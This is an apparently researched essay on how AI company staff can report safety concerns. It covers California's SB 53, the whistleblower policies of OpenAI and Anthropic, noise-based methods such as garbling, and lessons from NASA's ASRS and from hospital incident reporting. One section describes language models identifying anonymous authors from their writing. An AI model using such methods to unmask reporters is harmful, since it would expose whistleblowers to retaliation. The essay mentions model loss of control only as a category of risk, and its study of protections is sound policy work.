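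Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response, so it needs a way to reach someone whose name it doesn't know. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

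A director who has read the engineer's complaint and the company's response can ask why nobody reran the test. If the response is weak, the engineer will also find that out within about a month and can take the complaint elsewhere.

These rights belong to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a catastrophe or a deadly loss of control over a model. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the definition might include anyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk, and that courts may have to decide. An engineer who runs biology evaluations would probably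 qualify, but a product engineer who happened to see the logs might not. Contractors generally don't qualify, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

The reporter must also believe in good faith that the information indicates either a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

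A biological weapon is plainly the kind of danger the process is meant for. But a weak test shows only that the company has less evidence than it thinks, not that the model is dangerous. An engineer who believes that a longer test would reveal a serious ability could use the process in good faith, but it is less clear whether an engineer who thinks only that the evidence is thin could do so.

The engineer could also report a violation of the transparency rules on two grounds. Large developers must comply with the safety framework they publish, so a test that fell short of the framework could break the law. They also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the engineer might argue that the published rating is one. However, the law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would cover most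 honest differences of judgement.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report grave dangers even when nobody has broken a law, which narrows the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained of. It doesn't protect every warning that a company has assessed a risk badly.

### If the company works out who wrote the report

Under SB 53, a covered employee can use the internal process in good faith. To be protected against retaliation, however, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, which is a stricter standard. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an engineer could therefore use the anonymous channel properly, have their identity exposed, and have no claim under this part of the law. SB 53 also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

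Employees who do qualify must show in court that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding test for an employer, but to show that the report contributed, an anonymous author would presumably have to show that somebody at the company knew or suspected they had written it.

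*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives an example of how hard retaliation is to prove even when everyone knows who spoke. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

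The Institute also doubts the fines will deter anyone. California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A lawsuit could cost a company more.

The engineer could also go directly to the California Attorney General or a federal authority. But according to the Institute, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law, and the outside channels are not legally required to keep a reporter's identity confidential. SB 53 does not explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent. OpenAI still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

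### How the two policies compare with the law

Based on public evidence in January 2026, the Institute counted OpenAI as the only large frontier developer, so only OpenAI was publicly known to be required to give its staff an anonymous reporting process. That count relied on outsiders' knowledge of how much computing power companies had used in training, and it may now be outdated. Anthropic says in the RSP that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so it may send monthly updates that the RSP doesn't mention.

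| SB 53, for large developers | OpenAI's policy, January 2026 | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal process | Integrity Line, open to all personnel | Anonymous reports of potential RSP breaches |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | Misconduct: an update within 30 days. AI Safety Concerns: notice when the review ends | None stated |
| Reports and responses to officers and directors each quarter | None stated; Compliance may escalate individual cases | Quarterly updates to the Board on potential RSP breaches |
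| No duty to share a report with an officer or director it accuses | Conflict check for misconduct reports | A Board member is among the recipients of reports about the RSO |

AIWI reached a similar view of OpenAI in its preliminary assessment. It had sent the company 13 recommendations on the 2024 version of the policy and found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. (OpenAI said it had already begun revising the policy.) But AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notices telling staff of their rights under SB 53, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders.

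None of this proves that OpenAI is breaking the law. SB 53 requires a developer to send the updates but doesn't require its reporting policy to mention them, and AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do these things in practice. Still, the engineer has to decide whether to send a report before seeing how the company behaves, and the published policy may be the best guide available.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI does not limit who may use the anonymous channel for concerns under SB 53, and took this as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered by the law. But OpenAI may instead find it easier to run one hotline for everything, and a court could still decide that a particular user of the hotline was not a covered employee.

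The policy also has no appeal process for an engineer who thinks Compliance reached the wrong answer. Only the section for staff in the European Union includes a promise not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorized personnel without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. An engineer in San Francisco who gave their name to Compliance would have the general assurance that OpenAI shares information only with people who need to know.

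### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The engineer's report can't be traced in the same way through the other large American developers. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of the non-profit's safety survey of AI companies, Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

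These companies may have good channels that outsiders can't see, but SB 53 may not require all of them to have one. The law requires only large frontier developers to provide an anonymous process, and in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI classed xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one. The institute did not list Google or Meta as frontier developers, because they were not publicly known to have passed the computing threshold.

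Publishing a policy helps a company's own staff as well as outsiders. One insider AIWI spoke to in 2025 was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their main rules, so an engineer at either company can read them at home without anyone knowing.

### Nobody publishes the results

A published policy doesn't show whether a reporting channel works. To judge that, staff would want to know how many reports the company received, how many were anonymous, how long the company took to answer and what changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave all eight companies it graded a score of zero on whether they regularly measure such outcomes.

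In December 2025, AIWI wrote that no AI company had yet published reports on the usage and outcomes of its reporting channel. Anthropic has come closest. Its reporting policy commits it to checking compliance through ongoing monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI also says that, as part of a review, Anthropic once informally gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some information about how much staff use the channel.

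SB 53 will not fill this gap. The quarterly reports go to a company's own officers and directors. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, with names removed. The summary will cover only reports the Attorney General has reviewed, so it won't include the engineer's complaint if that stays inside the company.

The total number of reports would not be very informative either, because a company with few reports might have few problems or a staff that doesn't trust the hotline. AIWI suggests using the proportion of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, since people who feel safe are more willing to sign their names. OpenAI's Integrity Line also takes complaints about harassment, fraud and expenses, which could easily outnumber those about dangerous models. To decide whether to file a report, the engineer would need to know how many people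 had questioned a safety test and how often the company had then run it again.

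## How authors are identified, and how deniability can protect them

An anonymous hotline can withhold an engineer's name, but it has to pass on what the engineer wrote, and that may be enough for a colleague to guess who wrote it. Even if nobody recognises the note, the company's response can reveal that someone complained. Economists and statisticians have worked out ways to protect such people by deliberately adding noise, so that neither a recorded answer nor an investigation proves that anyone spoke up.

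### How a few details narrow the field

The anonymity set of a message is the group of people any of whom could have written it. Suppose 200 people have read a draft risk assessment, the minimum number of employees to whom Anthropic promises its complete Risk Reports. Any of them could have written a note saying only that the biology section is too optimistic. But if the note shows knowledge that only evaluation staff have, and a tenth of the readers work on evaluations, 20 possible authors remain. If it also mentions a remark from a meeting that a quarter of those 20 attended, five remain:

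200 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 5

Each fraction has to be a share of the people still in the set. If all 20 evaluation staff had gone to the meeting, mentioning it would not have narrowed the set further, even if few of the other readers were there.

When an anonymous note about time limits could have come from any of five people, its writer has less protection than a one-in-five chance suggests, because a manager won't consider all five equally likely. One of them may have asked about time limits the week before, while another was on holiday when the note arrived. The manager may also guess wrong and punish someone who didn't write it.

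A few details can single someone out even in a very large population, because each detail narrows the group of people who fit. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite an earlier finding that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States. They also used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person. In one test, they took Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two profiles, and tried to match the profiles. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, the method correctly matched 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those whose profiles had ten or more in common.

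In another test, which linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, a larger pool of candidates protected people surprisingly little. The share of people identified fell only from 68% to 55% when the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000. These people had once linked their two accounts publicly, and the researchers removed the links for the test. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably be more careful, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate how many such people the method would identify.

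### Recognising an author from the writing

An author can leave out every personal detail and still be recognisable. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models single texts and asked who had written them, without letting the models search the web. The most relevant texts were 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never made the reviewers' names public. A peer review closely resembles the engineer's complaint because in both a specialist explains what is wrong with a colleague's technical work. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

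The figure rose to 76% on a sample of 2,000 reviews when the researchers also gave the model a list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from. An employer has a similar list of its own staff, which is usually shorter.

The model relied on what it had learned about people from their published writing. It identified 76% of reviews by the people it rated as most familiar and none by those it rated as unknown. A well-known researcher is therefore much easier to identify this way than an engineer who has never published. But an employer could also give a model years of its staff's messages and documents for comparison, which Desai and colleagues did not test. A survey, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), describes a method that attributed code to the right programmer out of several hundred about two thirds of the time, using only one sample from each. If an engineer attaches a script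 to a complaint, the script may reveal more about who wrote it than the complaint does.

Having an AI model rewrite a text makes its author somewhat harder to identify. In a smaller set of private peer reviews, rewriting cut the share that two other models could attribute from about 41% to about 15%. The rewriting was meant to disguise the style but keep the content, so any clues in the content remained. Shorter texts were also harder to attribute, which is a reason to keep a complaint brief.

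These systems make mistakes. On recently published texts, when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. About one in eight of those answers named the wrong person, so a manager who trusted them would sometimes blame an innocent colleague.

### What to leave out of a report

A vague note would protect the engineer but be hard to check. Adding the exact test settings would let the investigator check it against the logs, but perhaps only the evaluation staff knew those settings. It would help the investigator most to know who set the time limit and what they said when someone objected, but those details might leave only two or three possible authors.

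The risk of being identified depends on how many people knew a detail, and a precise detail can be widely known. If 200 people can open the file that contains the test settings, an engineer can quote the exact time limit and still be one of 200 possible sources, unless the system records who opened the file. Engineers can therefore lower the risk by using precise facts that many colleagues could have found, and a company can help by letting more staff see settings and logs.

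Deniability won't work for every concern. For example, an engineer might be one of only three people who know that a colleague restarted a crashed test run without the hardest tasks. The company badly needs to hear about that, but the engineer can't describe it without becoming a suspect.

### How an investigation can give the author away

Even if the hotline never leaks and nobody could recognise the author from the note, a manager may still learn about the note from what the company does next. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) analyses this problem as a game with three players. A principal, such as a chief executive, wants to stop misconduct. An agent, such as a manager, may be misbehaving. A monitor, such as an employee on the manager's team, knows what the manager is doing and can report it.

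Suppose a manager tells an employee, "If anyone investigates me, I'll make you regret it." If the chief executive investigates only after a report, an investigation proves to the manager that the employee talked, even if the manager never sees the report. If the threat works, the employee stays silent and the manager never has to carry it out. A chief executive who reacts strongly to every report, and never acts without one, can therefore end up receiving no reports.

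The solution is to weaken the link between reports and investigations. If the chief executive sometimes investigates when nobody has complained, the manager can't tell whether a complaint prompted an investigation. The employee also has less reason to keep quiet, because they may face an angry manager even if they don't complain.

An AI developer could apply this idea to its safety tests. Suppose staff complain about two of 50 tests in a quarter. If the company reruns only those two, both evaluation teams know that someone complained. If it also reruns a randomly chosen fifth of the other 48, it reruns about 12 tests, and only about one in six of those reruns follows a complaint. The ten or so extra reruns cost money, but they may find flaws that nobody had noticed. The person in charge of the reruns can still read the full complaint and act on its details, so this is one of the few kinds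 of noise that could help an engineer with a unique technical concern. It would not protect an engineer whose note reached the evaluation team, and it does little about reasons for silence other than fear of punishment.

### Randomized response

Noise can also protect people when a company asks them a question directly. Stanley Warner proposed the first method of this kind in *Randomized Response* (1965), for surveys on embarrassing subjects. He imagined a population in which each person belongs to group A or group B and may not want to admit which. Each person gets a spinner that points to A with probability *p* and to B otherwise. They spin it where the interviewer can't see, and say only whether it points to their own group.

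A "yes" could come from a member of A whose spinner pointed to A, or from a member of B whose spinner pointed to B. The interviewer can't tell which. But the interviewer knows *p*, and can use it to estimate the size of group A. If *t* is the true share of people in A, the expected share of yeses is *tp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to the observed share, *L*, and solving for *t* gives

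*t* = (*L* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

For instance, if *p* is 0.75 and 35% of people say yes, the estimate is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%.

This privacy requires a larger survey. If half the population belongs to A, an ordinary survey of about 100 truthful people estimates the share with a standard error of 0.05. Warner calculated that getting the same standard error with the spinner set to 0.75 would take about 400 people. With the spinner set to 0.5, the answers provide no information about individuals or the group.

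The larger survey can still be worth it, because people lie when they are asked directly. Warner considered a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to group A and one in ten of those members denies it. A direct survey would put the share about six percentage points too low, and asking more people would not fix that. The noise from the spinner shrinks as the survey grows. In Warner's example, with *p* at 0.7 and truthful answers to the spinner survey, that survey's average squared error is 40% of the direct survey's. The noise remains large for a company that can ask only a dozen specialists.

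The method also relies on people following the spinner. In some later versions, people roll a die, say "yes" if they get a one or a two, and answer truthfully otherwise. Someone afraid of being seen to say yes can say no whatever they roll, and *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people often do. As more people do this, fewer yeses are due to the die, so each yes looks more incriminating and still more people avoid saying it. In a company that repeats the survey every few months, the protection could disappear.

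### Garbling

Garbling solves this problem by having the recording system add the noise. The respondent answers truthfully. The system records every yes as a yes, but records some noes as yeses, at a known rate. A nervous respondent can't undo this, so the data will contain false yeses even if everybody answers no.

Let *g* be the probability that the system records a no as a yes, and *t* the true share of yeses. The recorded yeses include all the true ones, plus a fraction *g* of everyone else. The observed share is therefore

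*L* = *t* + (1 − *t*)*g* = *g* + *t*(1 − *g*)

Subtracting *g* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *g* gives the estimate:

*t* = (*L* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Anthropic has surveyed 16 of its staff on whether a model crosses a threshold. In a survey of that size with *g* at 0.2, if a quarter of people would honestly answer yes, the system should record about 40% yeses, and the formula converts that back to (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.25.

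With direct and honest answers, the standard error would be √(0.25 × 0.75 / 16), or about 0.11. With garbling, it is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 16) / 0.80, or about 0.15. The company would need 32 garbled answers to match the precision of 16 direct ones. These figures treat the 16 people as a sample from a larger group. If the company wants only these 16 people's opinions, honest, direct answers would give the exact share, and garbling would introduce an error of about 0.11.

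In return, nobody can be sure that a recorded yes is real. In this example, it has a 62.5% chance of being real (0.25 / 0.40). If only 5% of people would truthfully say yes, the chance falls to about 21%, so someone with a rare opinion is better protected. A recorded no is always real, so the company has to know in advance which answer people are afraid to give and word the question so that this answer is "yes".

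Garbling is not much use for a concern that only one person has. The system will record an average of 3.2 yeses if none of the 16 has a concern and 4.0 if one does. Chance alone moves the count by about 1.6 either way, so nobody would notice the difference. The company also can't learn from the survey what the concern is, because someone has to write the question beforehand. A company that knew to ask whether the biology test was too short would already be close to finding the flaw. A broader question might do better, such as whether staff know of a safety test whose result they wouldn't rely on. A high share of yeses would give the company reason to look harder, though it still wouldn't know where to look.

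### A test in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's leaders wanted to learn how supervisors treated workers and agreed to a survey at two of its plants. Interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University phoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The final sample was 2,245 workers, and the analysis includes 2,143 of them.

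The researchers randomly assigned workers either to answer directly or to have their answers garbled. In the garbled group, the system recorded 20% of noes as yeses. Interviewers explained that the system would always record a yes as a yes but would sometimes record a no as a yes, so anyone who reported a problem would not be the only one. The researchers also varied whether interviewers spent extra time chatting with workers to build trust and whether interviewers asked for the worker's team or supervisor.

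| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it in the comparison group | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The comparison group answered directly, identified their team and had no extra chat. The increases are in the estimated share of workers who meant yes, after removing the false yeses. The percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment are very large partly because few people reported either when asked directly, but a rise of more than four percentage points is still large.

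Neither the extra chat nor leaving out team names had a clear effect. The second result is surprising, since leaving out the team increases the number of people who could have given an answer. Perhaps it did little because the interviewers had workers' phone numbers from the company's personnel department, so workers who doubted the promise of secrecy had no reason to think that omitting their team would hide them. Garbling, by contrast, gave them a way to deny their answer if it leaked.

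It is less certain that workers responded to the mathematics, because the explanation of garbling included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", which might have reassured people on its own. Two checks count against that explanation. More than 90% of the garbled group correctly answered both questions testing whether they understood the method. And when interviewers then asked everyone a different sensitive question directly, the garbled group was no more likely to say yes, whereas one would expect more yeses if they had simply come to trust the interviewers more. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the question open, and suggest repeating the experiment with the same reassuring words but only one forced yes in every hundred answers.

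Garbling also limited what the researchers could ask next. They asked workers who reported harassment directly whether they had also told the company, but they couldn't ask this in the garbled group. A follow-up question would have revealed which yeses were real, because someone whose no had been recorded as a yes would have nothing to describe. An AI developer would have the same difficulty, because an engineer couldn't tell an investigator what was wrong with the test without giving up deniability.

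For the same reason, a company can't fairly punish anyone on the strength of one garbled answer. Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as sending a manager on a training course or reviewing their work more thoroughly. They describe their experiment as the first of two steps recommended by Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory. Under that theory, a company should start with weak consequences and add noise until people are willing to report, then strengthen the consequences while keeping the noise the same. Stronger consequences might tempt some workers to make false accusations, but nobody in the factories tried the second step, so the experiment can't show how many would.

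### Holding a report until someone else makes the same one

An escrow is designed for people who would sign a complaint if they knew they weren't alone. The author gives a report to a third party, who keeps it sealed until a set number of other people have filed matching reports, then passes them all on together. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) discusses using escrows for sexual harassment, where reports match if they accuse the same person, and for corporate whistleblowing. No one has to come forward alone, and several independent accounts are harder to dismiss than one. As with a confidential report, the people who file must trust whoever holds the reports.

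An escrow achieves nothing without a second report. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that if one worker on a team had experienced sexual harassment and was willing to say so, there was only an 8% chance that a second worker had too. For threats, the chance was 17%. They conclude that escrows would rarely help in such a workplace, and that companies that wait for several victims to come forward will miss most cases.

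Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because these estimates cover only about seven surveyed workers per team, while the full teams averaged 53. They estimated that 7.7% of workers had been sexually harassed. At that rate, an average team would have about four victims, most of whom would not be among the seven surveyed. An escrow open to the whole team might find matches much more often than the estimated 8%.

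Technical concerns are harder to match than accusations against a named person. One engineer may write that the biology test was too short, and another that the model did badly because it had poor tools. Both doubt the same rating, but a third party without technical knowledge might file their reports separately. Matching reports by the name of the test rather than the alleged flaw would help.

Suppose an engineer knows that a colleague restarted a crashed run without the hardest tasks, and the only other people who know are the colleague and a loyal friend. Having a third party keep the engineer's report sealed until a matching one arrives wouldn't help, because the report would stay sealed while the company released the model. The engineer could ask the third party to open it before the release date whether or not a match arrived, but the company would then have a single report with three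 possible authors.

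## What hospitals learned from incident reporting

Hospitals have been asking staff to report danger for much longer than AI developers have, and they took much of their method from aviation. A nurse or doctor who sees a patient harmed, or nearly harmed, fills in a short form describing what happened. A safety officer reads it and decides whether to investigate, and the hospital may then change a procedure. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, urged hospitals to use such systems. It reasoned that hospitals can fix only the problems that caregivers identify and describe, according to the US health department's inspector general in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012).

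An investigator needs to question the person who wrote a report, but that person may want no record of having written it. The aviation system also handles this problem, which hotlines, garbled surveys and escrows leave largely unsolved.

### NASA learns the name and then destroys it

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, began their descent too early and hit a mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and barely missed the same mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but the other airlines heard nothing about the near miss.

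The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the next spring. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided it would learn more if somebody else received the reports. That makes sense, since few pilots want to describe their mistakes to the body that can suspend their licences. The FAA gave the job to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976.

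Each report carries a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually understand the report, and one of them may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved, and eventually destroys the original report.

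The report therefore starts out confidential and becomes anonymous. The analyst can talk to someone who was there, and a year later there is no file for a court or an angry manager to open. Only the reporter has the stamped strip, so no one else can prove who wrote the report. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never had a breach of confidentiality.

Pilots and others sent in about 400 reports a month in the programme's early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. NASA can't correct problems itself, so it sends alerts to people who can. For example, after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that crews could misread in bad weather. By the end of that year NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from about two million reports, or about one for every 280. It enters many of the other reports in a database that anyone can search.

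### Limited protection from penalties

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA does not use ASRS reports to punish people, but it may learn of a violation another way, perhaps from a controller. If the pilot has already reported the incident to NASA, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate.

This waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The stamped strip provides that proof, so pilots who want the waiver have to tell the FAA that they filed a report.

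Confidentiality has limits too. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names attached. NASA tells people not to send it such reports. The waiver also covers only FAA penalties, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot whose mistake it discovers.

### Who knows the reporter's name in a hospital

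Health services that borrowed from aviation made different choices about names. Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, which took effect in 2004, required hospital staff to report adverse events and barred employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them for doing so. Local safety staff could know who had reported and ask them questions, but the national database received the reports without names. The protection had no conditions like the FAA's, but it covered only the act of reporting, so an employer who learned about the mistake from someone else could still act on it.

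England had a similar division. Hospitals collected reports locally and sent them, without staff names, to the National Reporting and Learning System, a database that a newer service has since replaced. In the United States, each hospital largely designs its own system. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety* describes a system built for anonymous reports from surgical staff. It argues that most hospital systems are mandatory and identify the reporter, and that people under-report because such systems let the hospital blame individuals.

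A Canadian radiotherapy department reached the opposite conclusion when it revised its system. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* explains that the department refused anonymous reports, partly because an investigator who needed more detail would not know whom to ask. The system's developers also thought that offering anonymity might suggest to staff that the department punishes people, much as Detert and Burris argued about companies. They promised confidentiality instead, although they knew that earlier guidance had recommended allowing anonymous reports. That guidance treated frequent anonymous reports as a sign that staff expect punishment, and a department that refuses such reports cannot use them to detect this.

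Junior doctors in England who helped develop a tool for raising everyday concerns liked being able to choose between leaving their contact details and staying anonymous. But according to *Developing the 'gripes' tool for junior doctors to report concerns*, they pointed out that leaving out a name hides very little on a ward with only one junior doctor. They wanted to know who would read their concerns, and said they would be more willing to use a tool run by experienced trainee doctors.

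### Does anonymity bring in more reports?

Anonymity probably does lead hospital staff to report more incidents, but the evidence is fairly weak for such an old question. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous and confidential electronic system. But the hospital changed several things at once, and a form that is easier to find and fill in could account for part of the increase. We also can't tell from the figure whether staff cared that nobody knew their names or only that their managers didn't.

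In the same study, nurses said what would make them report their own injuries, such as being stuck by a used needle. Anonymous or confidential reporting appealed to 58.6% of them, about as many as wanted an explicit no-blame policy (59.1%) or a promise that reporting would not affect their appraisals (57.3%). Feedback on what came of their reports appealed to 55.2%, and shorter forms to 48.7%. The nurses were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Still, they seem to have wanted protection from consequences, and anonymity is only one way to provide it.

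Earlier research gives a similar impression. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed the literature and counted 75 mentions of reporting procedures that encourage staff to report. Of these, 16 concerned anonymity or confidentiality, 21 the format of the report, and 15 making reporting simpler. These counts show how often researchers and their subjects bring up each factor, but they don't measure how much it affects reporting.

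*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* compared English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Trusts that kept reports confidential, encouraged reporting and gave staff feedback received significantly more reports, and trusts whose staff thought people were punished for reporting received significantly fewer. Well-run trusts may do all of these things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of confidentiality.

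None of this work compares anonymous and confidential reporting in otherwise similar hospitals, and there is even less evidence on whether anonymous reports contain less detail or lead to fewer improvements. The radiotherapy department's worry about unanswerable questions is reasonable, and the phone calls at ASRS show how one system avoids the problem, but neither shows how much information is lost when reports are anonymous. A hospital group could measure this by randomly assigning wards to anonymous or confidential reporting and having reviewers judge the reports without knowing which system they came from.

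### What staff leave out

To measure how much harm staff fail to report, researchers need a source other than staff reports. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, used the medical records of a random sample of 795 patients from three large American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers" that suggest something went wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether the patient had been harmed, and physicians checked their conclusions.

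This method found 354 harmful events. An automated search of the hospitals' billing and discharge codes found 35. The hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1% of the 393 events that the three methods found in total. Classen and colleagues chose hospitals with strong safety programmes, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low count. At one of the hospitals, a more exhaustive review of the records showed that the reporting system had missed every patient in the sample who came to harm.

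The HHS OIG study covered many more hospitals. Its reviewers started with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were insured by Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured these events. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%).

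Staff were no better at reporting the most serious cases. They had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. Hospitals might have failed to find some old reports or chosen not to hand them over, so the true overall reporting rate could be somewhat higher than 14%.

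Hospital administrators thought that 62% of all events went unreported because staff had not seen them as something to report. Often nobody had made an obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. If staff had reported all of those, the share captured would have risen from 14% to 38%. Even an anonymous channel that removed all fear of reporting would therefore have missed most of the harm.

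That conclusion depends on what administrators believed about their staff, and they may not be able to tell a nurse who kept quiet out of fear from one who noticed nothing. But the pattern of reports gives the conclusion some support. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters. A fall is sudden and visible, while a catheter infection develops slowly and is common enough to seem normal. It's hard to see why fear would stop staff from reporting catheter events but not falls.

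The HHS inspector general's 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had still missed half of the harm events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals captured 94 (about 35%) of 266 events among patients discharged in October 2018 and missed 49%. It was unclear whether they had captured the rest.

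This looks like a large improvement on 14%, but the newer study also counted harm that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals found most of the captured events through reviews of medical records and live patient monitoring. So they may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had passed on only five of the 15 recorded events that they were required to report to the authorities.

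### Why better-led wards had more errors

If staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong, the number of reports depends on two things. Let *E* be the number of harmful events on a ward and *q* the share that staff report. The number of reports is

*R* = *E* × *q*

In a hypothetical example, staff on one ward report five of its 100 errors, while staff on another report 20 of its 40. A manager who judges the wards by the number of reports will praise the one with more errors and send inspectors to the one with fewer. The inspectors may then frighten nurses there into reporting less, which would lower that ward's total even if errors did not fall.

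Amy Edmondson, whose later survey of manufacturing teams made psychological safety a familiar idea, came across this problem in hospitals. Her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* compared drug errors on eight nursing units over six months. Nurse investigators collected the errors from patients' charts and what staff told them. Separately, staff filled in a questionnaire about their manager and how well they worked together.

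Units where staff gave their manager and their working relationships higher ratings tended to have more recorded errors, though Edmondson had expected the better-led units to have fewer. The highest error rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who did not know the units' error rates, then observed them and interviewed staff. Staff on the units with many recorded errors tended to talk about mistakes openly, while nurses on some of the others expected blame. Edmondson concluded that the good units probably did not make more mistakes but were more willing to reveal them.

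She studied only eight units and couldn't count the errors that nobody revealed, so this remains an inference. It is a convincing one, though, and it implies that the number of reports alone is not enough to judge a reporting channel. An AI company that counts reports from its evaluation staff also needs an independent estimate of *E*, like the one Classen and colleagues obtained from medical records, or at least some idea of whether *q* has changed.

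### Reports that nobody learns from

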